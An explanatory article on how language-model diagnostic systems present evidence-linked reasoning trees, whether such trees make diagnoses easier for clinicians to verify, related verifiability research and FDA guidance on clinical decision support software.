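# Evidence-linked reasoning trees in diagnosis by language models, and whether they make answers easier to verify

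## What a diagnostic reasoning tree shows and what there is to check

An evidence-linked reasoning tree sets out the diagnoses that a computer system proposes. Each branch starts with a diagnosis, followed by the reasoning for it and then the evidence, such as a symptom, a laboratory value, a finding on a scan or sometimes a medical source. Researchers build these systems on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a question. The designers hope the layout will let a clinician check an answer instead of taking it on trust.

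### What makes a diagnosis complex

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee on diagnostic error, describes diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis and then gathers more information. The working diagnosis is often a list of conditions that could each explain the patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis. The clinician narrows the list as results come in. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician verifies the leading one by checking whether it accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is appropriate.

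A patient often has more than one diagnosis. In *Tree-of-Reasoning*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 952 hospital inpatients to test a diagnostic system of the same name. One patient, a 70-year-old man, came in after two months of hoarseness. His record lists seven diagnoses: laryngeal cancer, an opening that surgeons made in his windpipe, sinusitis, a liver cyst, a fatty liver, a kidney stone and calcification in the prostate. A system that found only the cancer would have identified the most important diagnosis but missed the other six.

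The same record shows how scattered the evidence can be. The man's tumor appears in the laryngoscopy, the CT and MRI scans and the pathology report, but his kidney stone appears only in an abdominal ultrasound. His blood tests were close to normal. Checking all seven diagnoses means opening several documents, which different specialists wrote for different purposes.

Symptoms are also ambiguous. The National Academies point out that there are thousands of diseases but far fewer symptoms. A complaint such as fatigue rules out few diseases. Older patients with pneumonia may have no fever or cough and simply seem lethargic or confused.

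Rare conditions add a further difficulty because few physicians have seen them. In February 2026, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...* tested seven language models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best model ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, an older, conventional program that works from standardized descriptions of symptoms, did so in 35.5%. These results give an idea of how hard such cases are, though the comparison may already be out of date because it did not include the newest models.

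### How a language model arrives at a differential

The simplest method is to give a model the case and ask for a list of possible diagnoses. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE produced ten ranked diagnoses from the text of each case. The correct one was on the list in 59.1% of cases and at the top in 29.2%. Clinicians working without assistance had it on their own lists in 33.6%. These results come from an older generation of models, and the cases are puzzles rather than ordinary clinic work. Still, in about half of the lists that contained the correct diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis ranked higher, so a physician reading such a list needs some way to tell which entry to believe.

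Developers have two common ways of improving on the plain request. One is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or past cases that resemble the question and gives them to the model before it answers. The other is to use agents, which are language models given a role, instructions and sometimes tools. An agent works through several steps or together with other agents.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a current example of the agent approach. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a single model simulates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third looks for evidence against whatever the others favor. The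 remaining two watch costs and review the work. On 304 journal cases, the system was correct about 83% of the time, compared with about 36% for physicians who could look things up.

One of its cases was a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone pursued a nerve disorder through several tests because of the leg weakness, and ended with an explanation that combined many factors. The panel connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and confirmed scurvy. The leg weakness was real, but a nerve disorder did not explain the bleeding gums.

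A bare list of diagnoses hides this kind of omission. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) argues that language models still go directly from the wording of a case to a diagnosis without showing the inferences in between. The project trains models on step-by-step diagnostic records from 10,400 hospital admissions. The models extract the symptoms, rank the diagnoses, then rank them again once the laboratory results are in.

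Physicians want to see the intermediate steps too. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians about how they judge a case analysis and used the answers to draw up a set of criteria. One criterion is sound reasoning, defined partly as "traceable clinical logic". One physician added that even the clearest line of questioning is no help if the diagnosis is wrong. When physicians scored analyses against these criteria, their scores for correct diagnosis and sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.76. However, they could see reference answers while scoring, whereas a clinician on a ward has to judge the reasoning without knowing whether the diagnosis is correct.

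Persuasive prose makes a model's diagnostic reasoning harder to check. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (September 2026) warns that output can be fluent and convincing even when the reasoning behind it is incomplete or unsupported by the details of the case.

### Findings about the patient and knowledge about medicine

In these systems, "evidence" can mean either patient findings or general medical knowledge. Patient findings are facts about one person, such as a cough, a potassium level or a shadow on a scan. Physicians interpret those facts using general medical knowledge, which is found in guidelines, research papers, textbooks and reports of past cases. A diagnosis needs both kinds of evidence. For example, fever supports a diagnosis of infection only because infections are known to cause fever.

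A reader can check a finding against the patient's record. The usual faults are a misread value, an old result or a symptom that nobody recorded. General knowledge can be checked against the literature, but there is an additional problem. The model can correctly quote a genuine guideline whose recommendation concerns patients quite unlike this one.

Language models are much better at picking out the relevant information about a patient than at matching it to medical evidence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on Chinese-language material. Every model correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. The researchers then gave the models 365 real laboratory reports without saying what the clinical problem was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.770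 for picking out the relevant patient information and 0.165 for matching it to medical evidence.

The second figure probably overstates the models' ignorance of the rules. To score on matching, a response had to state the rule that applied and name a source for it, and all ten systems scored higher on applying rules (0.366 on average) than on matching. Models seem to use some rules that they do not write down. This makes little difference to someone checking the answer, who still has no source to open.

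### One tree: pneumonia or tuberculosis

Peng and colleagues print a short example of a tree from their system, in which several agents play specialists. This tree comes from the agent that reads imaging. It sets out two explanations for a lung illness. One is aspiration pneumonia, an infection that follows when food, drink or saliva gets into the airways. The other is tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs. A nucleic acid test for tuberculosis looks for the bacterium's genetic material. Here is the tree, in slightly simplified wording.

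| Level | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Aspiration pneumonia (*Staphylococcus aureus*, *E. coli*) | Tuberculosis |
| Reasoning | Patchy densities and thickening around the airways and vessels suggest infection, which fits aspiration pneumonia | Long-standing cough, recurring fever and multiple inflamed areas suggest tuberculosis, despite a negative nucleic acid test |
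| Evidence | Patchy increase in density in both lungs | Long-standing cough and recurring fever |
| Evidence | Thickening around the airways and vessels | Multiple inflamed areas and widened airways on imaging |
| Evidence | History of choking on food; weak cough reflex | Negative nucleic acid test, with a note that false negatives are possible |

The top level of the tree lists the diagnoses without ranking them or giving their probabilities. They are not mutually exclusive, since a patient can have both diseases. The pneumonia heading also names two bacteria, but none of the three items beneath it could identify a bacterium. That would normally take a laboratory culture or a similar test, and the branch lists none.

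The middle level gives the reasoning, in one sentence for each disease. This reasoning relies on general medical knowledge, in this case that a certain pattern on a scan suggests infection, but no source is given for it. A lung specialist would not need a source for a claim this basic, but the template has no place for one when the claim is less familiar.

The bottom level lists patient findings. Although the agent's task is to read images, about half of the findings (the choking, the cough and fever, and the nucleic acid test) come from elsewhere. Each item is a short phrase with no date and no pointer to a particular report, so a physician who wanted to confirm the choking episode would have to search the record for it.

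The last entry under tuberculosis is odd because it lists a negative test for the disease as evidence for it. The remark beside it is true, since even a correctly performed test can give a false negative, as the National Academies note. But this only explains why the result does not rule tuberculosis out, and does not make the result evidence that the patient has it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a physician puts the chance of tuberculosis at 30% before the test, and that the test detects 80% of true cases and comes back negative in 98% of people without the disease. A negative result then multiplies the odds of tuberculosis by (1 − 0.80) / 0.98, or about 0.2. This lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.09, and the probability from 30% to about 8%. With a less sensitive test, a negative result would lower the probability by less, but it would not raise it unless the test were worse than chance.

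The agents' instructions may explain how the entry got there. Peng and colleagues ask their agents to summarize the supporting evidence for each possible disease, and the template has no line for evidence against it. An agent can therefore report a contrary result only in the reasoning or as support, and here it did both. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a prompt with an instruction to review the case again and drop any disease that clearly conflicts with it. This instruction covers contrary findings, but the required output is only a list of diagnoses and a list of further tests, so a reader would not learn which finding ruled out which disease.

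### Four checks

"Is there evidence for this?" turns out to be several questions, and the tuberculosis branch can pass some while it fails others.

A statement is traceable if its source exists and the reader can find it. For "long-standing cough and recurring fever", the source would be a note in the patient's record about those symptoms. For a claim about medicine, it would be a real article or guideline.

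An entry is supported if its source confirms it. If the note describes a cough of five days, the entry for a long-standing cough is traceable, because the note exists, but unsupported, because five days is not long-standing. The reader has to read the note to find this out. The entry for the negative test could pass both checks, because the laboratory report exists and the result in it is negative.

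Evidence is sufficient if it justifies the diagnosis even when weighed with the findings against the diagnosis and those not yet obtained. The tuberculosis branch may fail this test even if every item in it is accurate, because one item counts against the diagnosis. A reader also cannot judge sufficiency from a single branch, because pneumonia would be expected to cause the same cough, fever and inflamed areas in the lungs.

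Language models are comparatively bad at weighing rival diagnoses. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, had 32 models work through 20 complex blood-cancer cases, requesting information one item at a time. The models averaged 66.6% for the diagnosis and 43.6% for their handling of the alternatives, which was every model's weakest skill. Yet when the researchers rated the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale meant for clinicians, 91% of the ratings reached the threshold for high quality. Models with better-rated reasoning tended to be more accurate, but there were exceptions such as GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 8.9 out of 10 for reasoning and had below-median accuracy.

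The structure of the reasoning is not much of a guide to whether the answer is correct either. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) converts models' diagnostic reasoning into diagrams of findings, diagnoses and the relations between them, and measures how alike two models' diagrams are. The similarity was 0.488 when both models had the right diagnosis and 0.484 when both had a wrong one. The test is indirect because it compares models with each other rather than with a correct line of reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that a well-formed tree indicates a correct answer.

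The remaining check is whether the displayed path is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. An agent might settle on tuberculosis because a retrieved passage discussed it, and then pick findings from the record that fit. The tree would look the same as if those findings had led to the diagnosis, and checking it against the patient's record would not reveal the difference. In the system of Peng and colleagues, the retrieved passages go into each specialist's instructions but do not appear in the tree, so a reader cannot see whether they had any influence. Whether a path is faithful also does not determine whether the diagnosis is correct.

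An answer is verifiable when the material that comes with it lets a reader tell, with reasonable effort, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have also developed formal measures of verifiability. A link from a statement to its source spares the reader a long search when a record runs to hundreds of pages. It is much less clear whether the link helps a physician see that a source has been misread, that the evidence falls short, or that the model reached its answer by another route. Even when a link makes a check easier, a busy clinician may skip the check or be reassured simply because the link is there. The open questions are which of the four checks an evidence link makes easier, and whether clinicians who have such links catch more of the wrong diagnoses.

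## How verifiability is defined and measured

Designers of AI systems often add explanations to the systems' advice, hoping that people will then accept good advice and reject bad advice. Most experiments have found no such effect. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is because an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, or work out whether it is correct. Many explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer, which Fok and Weld consider less important for a single decision.

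Their test of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. Raising the person's accuracy is not enough to pass this test. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, almost any explanation can raise the person's accuracy by persuading them to accept every answer, but the pair then does no better than the AI alone.

Even a poor system is of some use if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80% of images correctly and an AI that labels only 10% correctly. The AI's explanations let the person tell perfectly when it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers, rejects its mistakes, and labels the other 90% of the images unaided. The expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%, two percentage points higher than the person's accuracy alone.

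### Hard to solve, quick to check

Fok and Weld illustrate the theory with a maze. An AI is asked whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws the route. A person can then check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of solving the maze or trusting the AI. Solving the maze may mean exploring every passage, while the work of checking grows only with the length of the route.

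Computer scientists study many problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One is graph coloring, which involves deciding whether three colors are enough to color a network of points so that no two connected points match. Finding a coloring can take an extremely long time for a large network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The comparison with mazes is loose because a computer solves a maze easily, though for a person both tasks are slow to solve and quick to check.

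Even in the maze example, a drawn line settles the question quickly only if it shows a valid route. If the line runs through a wall, the drawing is wrong, but another route may still exist, so the person has to solve the maze.

A variation with three exits, in which the AI has to say which exit has the shortest route from the start, is harder to check. If the AI draws only the route to its chosen exit, the person learns nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest route to each of the three exits, but they did not test this. The prediction may be optimistic, because a person could compare the lengths of the three routes but could not tell from them whether the AI had missed a shorter route to any exit.

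### Evidence from earlier experiments

To support the theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies in which an AI advised people, and judged whether the explanation in each enabled verification. They decided that it did in five cases, all of which showed complementary performance. The tasks were solving mazes and answering quiz, reference and multiple-choice questions.

In the other 24 cases, the explanation did not enable verification. Most of these explanations showed which features of the input had influenced the AI most. In 21 of the 24 cases, the person and the AI together did not beat whichever of them did better alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The 21 cases include the only result about patient care, which comes from a study of sepsis treatment.

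The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than five out of five suggests. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were out, and deciding what "enables verification" leaves some room for choice. The successful tasks also had definite answers, and none was medical. Two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts. In one, people read a fixed written argument for the AI's answer and got no complementary benefit. In the other, where people could interact with the AI about its reasons, they did. The form of the explanation therefore seems to matter as well as the task.

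### Where diagnosis falls on the spectrum

Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and the same kind of explanation can be enough to verify one answer but not another. In one of their examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, so a reader can verify the answer from the highlight alone. In another, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A person who reads only the highlights would accept a wrong answer.

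A diagnostic tree contains both kinds of statement. When a branch cites a potassium level, a physician can check the number against the laboratory report. A kidney stone is nearly as easy to confirm if an ultrasound report mentions it and the physician trusts the radiologist. The step from the findings to a diagnosis is harder to verify, more like the film review, because every finding in the branch may be genuine while the record contains others that point to a different disease.

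A single branch of a reasoning tree cannot show which of several diseases is most likely. A tree with a branch for each disease is better, but the physician still cannot see from it whether the system left out a disease or the best evidence for one. A badly argued branch for tuberculosis is a reason to distrust the system, but the patient may still have tuberculosis.

Some diagnoses become easier to verify as results arrive, as scurvy did in the earlier case once the vitamin C test came back. For other conditions, there is no decisive test, or the physician has to act before the result is back. Fok and Weld note that no explanation can remove this uncertainty. Their example is predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, which the facts available at the time do not fully determine.

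Verifiability also depends on the reader. For their theory, Fok and Weld borrow from psychological research on when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. The group needs shared concepts and enough information to solve the problem. The other members need to know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A hematologist may see at once that a proposed blood cancer does not fit the findings, while a general physician reading the same tree would not, and both may be short of time on a busy ward.

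Fok and Weld also discuss a design without a recommendation. The system presents evidence for and against several options, and the person decides. This may keep people from settling on one answer too early, though it takes them more effort. The pneumonia and tuberculosis tree would be close to this design if it had a place for evidence against each disease.

### A score for verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as a numerical measure of how well a justification lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. The justification is whatever reasoning or explanation the model displays with its answer. The reader can be a person or another language model.

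The method compares two judgments of the same answer. In the first, a reader sees only the question and the answer, and says whether the answer is right. In the second, a reader also sees the justification. The same reader or different readers can make the two judgments. Zhu and colleagues then sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the judgment without the justification was correct. Within each group, they calculate how often readers with the justification judge correctly. The balanced score is the average of the four rates.

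To see why they average over groups, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Without the justifications, readers accept 80 of the right answers and reject 4 of the wrong ones. The table shows how two readers might do with the justifications, one who accepts every answer and one who is more careful.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly by a reader who accepts everything | Judged correctly by a careful reader |
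|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, judged correctly without the justification | 80 | 80 (100%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Right answer, misjudged without it | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong answer, judged correctly without it | 4 | 0 (0%) | 3 (75%) |
| Wrong answer, misjudged without it | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| Raw accuracy | 100 | 90% | 91% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The two readers have nearly the same raw accuracy, even though the careful one catches six of the ten wrong answers and rejects five right ones, while the other accepts every answer and catches none. The reader who accepts everything gets a balanced score of (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5, the same as random guessing would earn. A perfect score is 1.

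Because the weights are equal, the four wrong answers in the third group count as much as the eighty right ones in the first, and changing a single judgment among those four moves the score by about 0.06. The score becomes less stable as the model gets more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers to measure.

The score also doesn't measure how long checking takes. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful because it makes checking easier, but a justification that takes ten seconds to check could earn the same balanced score as one that takes an hour. A physician with a full clinic might skip the longer check.

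### What raises the score and what does not

Zhu and colleagues tested seven language models on mathematics problems and general knowledge questions, with three smaller models as readers. The more accurate models did not give more verifiable justifications, and often gave less verifiable ones. On a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly and had a balanced score of 0.57, while the small model OLMo2-7B answered 75% correctly and had a balanced score of 0.76.

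The whole difference came from the wrong answers. Readers judged DeepSeek-V3's correct answers slightly more accurately than OLMo2-7B's. But when readers had misjudged a wrong answer without its justification, they caught the error after seeing the justification in 47% of cases for OLMo2-7B and only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model.

One exception to the trend is Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90% of a set of competition-level mathematics problems correctly and had the highest balanced score of the seven models, at 0.83. The difficulty of the questions may also explain part of the trend. A model that gets 96% of them right fails mostly on the hard ones, where a reader would struggle to spot an error in anyone's reasoning. Sorting answers by the judgment made without the justification corrects for this only roughly. None of the seven models is current, so the specific scores matter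 less than the finding that a model can be more accurate without its answers being easier to verify.

Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through successive stages of training and concluded that verifiability stayed flat while accuracy rose. However, on the arithmetic problems, one model's balanced score rose from 0.74 to 0.84 as its accuracy rose from 32% to 88%. Most of the improvement came when the developers trained the model on example answers. The score fell somewhat after the next stage, in which the model learned from people's or other models' preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes all answers more fluent, including the wrong ones, and so removes cues that readers could have used to spot errors.

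Rewriting the justifications did not help consistently. Zhu and colleagues tried a more formal style, a simpler one, and a version in numbered steps. The numbered version is the closest to a reasoning tree, because each step had to contain a single calculation, claim or deduction that a reader could check separately. Across three models and four sets of questions, it changed the balanced score by between −0.05 and +0.04, and it lowered the score for all three models on the arithmetic problems. Making a model sound less certain when its confidence was low also had little effect, because the models' confidence often did not indicate when they were wrong.

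Two methods that added information did better. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08, but it did not work reliably for general knowledge. For general knowledge, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification and add a visible note to any that was false or that it could not verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

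These gains are modest, and the fact-checking result depends on a checker that knows more than the original model. The result still applies fairly directly to diagnosis. Readers have something new to test an argument against when they are told that the cited laboratory value is wrong, or that another system reached a different diagnosis from the same record, but not when the argument is merely split into neat steps.

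It is uncertain how far the results apply to physicians. Zhu and colleagues did not test medical questions, and they say that medicine may present different problems. Mathematics problems and general knowledge questions have answer keys, but a correct diagnosis in a hospital may take weeks to establish and is occasionally never known. The model readers also had only the text they were given, whereas a physician can consult the patient's record.

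In a small human check, nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 mathematics problems. Each student saw eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is four judgments out of 152, which is no sign that the justifications helped but is too small to show that they did harm. Agreement between the students and the model readers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though "moderate" would be a better word.

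### The legal version

US law has a related idea of verifiability. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from medical device rules, so developers can sell it without clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must work with medical information and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional and be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for them, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

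The agency explains how it interprets these conditions in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the current version on January 29, 2026, to replace one from earlier that month, which had itself replaced guidance from 2022. The recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. To meet the condition on independent review, the agency recommends that the software or its labeling give professionals:

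- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the clinical studies that tested it
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input

The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. An evidence-linked tree could show this. The agency also warns against overloading the reader and advises developers to start with the details that matter most for the decision.

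In one of its examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if, among other things, it identifies the guidelines it uses, describes how the patient matches their criteria and says whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software that ranks treatments for depression tells the professional which patient information it used, but fails because it neither provides the full reports of the studies behind the ranking nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

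On its own, the pneumonia and tuberculosis tree would fall short of the kidney example because it cites no guideline and does not list the expected results that are missing. Whether the software is exempt also depends on where the imaging findings come from. The FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information, so software can use one and remain exempt. Software that analyzes the scan itself, or a file of a patient's genetic variants, is a device, however well it explains its conclusions.

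Under the guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, provided that the software meets the other conditions and a professional reviews and finalizes the result. The software may present a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable, but the professional would then have no rival branches to compare.

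Unlike the balanced score, the legal condition depends on whether developers intend professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA mostly recommends what information developers should provide, and says only that some developers may need to test whether their design works for its users. A developer could therefore provide all of that information without showing that professionals reject more of the wrong recommendations.

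The agency recognizes that having the information is not enough when time is short. It regards software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis or stroke alarm, as a device because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency has not settled when a decision counts as urgent or explained how AI-based products could meet the conditions.

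In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on generative AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to treat measurements, laboratory-type tests and signal processing as riskier because users often cannot verify the basis for the output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not said which generative AI functions count as devices.

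Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported in October that health care provider groups were urging the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argued that the companies that make these tools are best placed to evaluate them.

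## How the Tree-of-Reasoning system builds its evidence tree

The pneumonia and tuberculosis tree came from a single agent in Tree-of-Reasoning, a system Peng and colleagues published in 2025. The complete system divides a patient's record among four agents, has them comment on one another's trees, and produces one tree for the whole patient. Peng and colleagues published the agents' instructions and tested the system with individual parts removed. Their results help distinguish the tree's usefulness to the agents from its usefulness to a reader.

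### Four agents and their data

Each agent plays one kind of doctor and starts with one kind of data:

- The outpatient doctor gets the patient's age, sex, complaints, history and physical examination.
- The laboratory doctor gets the results of blood, urine and other tests.
- The radiology doctor gets the written reports of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and ultrasounds.
- The pathology doctor gets the reports on biopsies and surgical specimens.

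All four agents are the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, with different instructions. The radiology agent has no special training in radiology and reads only the hospital's report on a scan, not the scan itself. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of such systems, cautions that simulating roles does not by itself establish clinical validity.

Before an agent answers, retrieval software searches research papers in PubMed, the medical reference StatPearls, textbooks and Wikipedia. It ranks passages mainly by the words they share with the query and adds the top three to the agent's instructions.

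The agent then picks out the abnormal findings, lists diseases that could explain them, gives its reasoning for each disease and summarizes the supporting evidence. It must output only the tree, which has no place for the initial list of abnormal findings. If the agent picks out an abnormal result but does not attach it to any disease, the reader cannot tell that the agent noticed it.

### Discussion and the final choice

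The agents next discuss their trees for up to two rounds of two turns each. At every turn, the system prompts each agent to decide whether to contribute, and encourages it to do so whenever it could clarify its position or persuade the others. A contributing agent chooses which of the others to address and tells them where it agrees or disagrees, what it would add and how to combine their views. If every agent addressed the other three at every turn, they would exchange 48 comments about one patient. After each round, every agent rewrites its tree in response to the comments.

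Peng and colleagues call this cross-verification and describe it as a discussion that leads to consensus, but their algorithm has no step that checks whether the agents agree. The reviewers are also copies of one model, so they could all miss a mistake that the model tends to make.

Finally, the model plays the head of the medical team. It receives the patient's record, the agents' latest opinions and a list of possible diagnoses, then outputs the letters of the diagnoses it selects, followed by the final tree, which is the one the reader sees. Language models write their output from beginning to end, so the model has already chosen the diagnoses when it starts this tree, though the agents' earlier trees can affect the choice.

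### The breast cancer case

Peng and colleagues illustrate the system with a 76-year-old woman who had found a lump in her left breast a week earlier. The outpatient agent starts with this history, and the pathology agent starts with a biopsy report of invasive carcinoma. The radiology agent has reports of a mass in the breast, nodules in the lungs and abnormal areas in the thyroid. The laboratory agent has results showing raised levels of thyroid antibodies, glucose, cholesterol and uric acid.

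The published example omits the agents' separate trees and their discussion, and gives only the final tree. It has six branches, shortened here.

| Diagnosis | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast carcinoma | A hard, painless, poorly mobile mass, confirmed by imaging and pathology | Painless lump; suspicious imaging; biopsy result |
| Thyroid cancer | Low-density areas and raised antibodies could mean cancer or autoimmune disease | Imaging; raised antibodies; earlier thyroid surgery |
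| Pulmonary nodules | The nodules may be metastases and need further tests | Nodules on imaging; breast cancer on biopsy; high suspicion of spread |
| Diabetes | Raised glucose suggests diabetes, but a further blood test is needed to confirm it | Raised glucose |
| Hyperlipidemia | Raised cholesterol indicates hyperlipidemia | Raised total and LDL cholesterol |
| Gout or hyperuricemia | Raised uric acid suggests either, but symptoms or further tests are needed | Raised uric acid |

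All six diagnoses match the hospital's, but the evidence for them varies a great deal. The biopsy confirms the breast cancer, but the reasoning in that branch also cites a raised count of CD3+ cells, a type of immune cell. This is not a recognized sign of breast cancer and does not appear among the evidence. The reasoning also describes the lump as poorly mobile, while the history printed by Peng and colleagues says "average activity", which apparently means "average mobility". The physical examination may have found something different, but the tree has no pointer that would let a reader check.

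The thyroid branch is weaker because its reasoning leaves open whether the woman has cancer or an autoimmune disease, and none of the three findings distinguishes between them. The earlier surgery might settle the question if it removed a cancer, but the tree omits the reason for the operation. Peng and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same record. Its answer, "thyroid nodules", was counted as an error, although the evidence in the tree supports nodules better than it supports cancer.

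In the lung branch, the first item of evidence repeats the diagnosis. The other two concern whether the nodules are metastases, a separate question, and a "high suspicion" of spread is a conclusion rather than a finding. The system also selected diabetes even though its reasoning included the need for a confirmatory test. A physician who accepted only well-supported branches would have rejected several correct diagnoses in this tree.

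### Tree of Thoughts and entailment trees

The system's name resembles that of an earlier method, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), but the two trees have different purposes. *Tree of Thoughts* uses a tree to search for an answer. Each point in the tree is a partial solution, and the branches leading from it are alternative next steps. The model proposes several steps, rates how promising they are, and drops the poor ones. In some versions it can also go back and try another branch.

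One test is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might begin with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then continue with 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step the model rates the candidates as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program keeps the best five. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning. About 60% of the single-line attempts had already gone wrong after the first step and could not recover.

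All six branches of the breast cancer patient's tree are part of the answer, whereas the user of a Tree of Thoughts needs only the branch that succeeds. Tree-of-Reasoning has no procedure for scoring and pruning branches, although an agent may drop a disease when it revises its tree. The final tree therefore records the reasons for the selected diagnoses but not the alternatives that the agents abandoned.

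Entailment trees resemble the evidence tree more closely. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) wanted an explanation to show how an answer follows from known facts. The top of the tree is a statement combining a question with its answer, and the bottom consists of facts. Every statement above the bottom must follow from the statements directly beneath it. For example, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" together imply that a mirror reflects light.

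In Dalvi and colleagues' system, the facts at the bottom of the tree come from a supplied text in which each sentence has an identifier. The model builds the tree by listing these identifiers, so it cannot alter a fact, and a reader can look up each one. In Tree-of-Reasoning, by contrast, the model writes the evidence in its own words. Dalvi and colleagues also tried a version in which the model wrote the facts itself. They judged about 35% of a sample of those trees valid and informative, and noted that such models can produce false or nonsensical facts.

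Even with supplied facts, the trees were hard to build. Dalvi and colleagues trained models on trees that annotators had written for grade-school science questions. A model built a perfect tree for 35% of the questions when it was given exactly the right sentences, 26% when the input also included irrelevant sentences, and 3% when the system had to find the facts in a large collection. The automatic scoring was too strict, since people accepted 58% of a sample from the easiest task. The models are now very old, but the kinds of error are still informative. When the researchers examined individual steps from imperfect trees, the most common errors were conclusions that did not follow and conclusions that merely repeated one of the facts, much as the lung nodule branch does.

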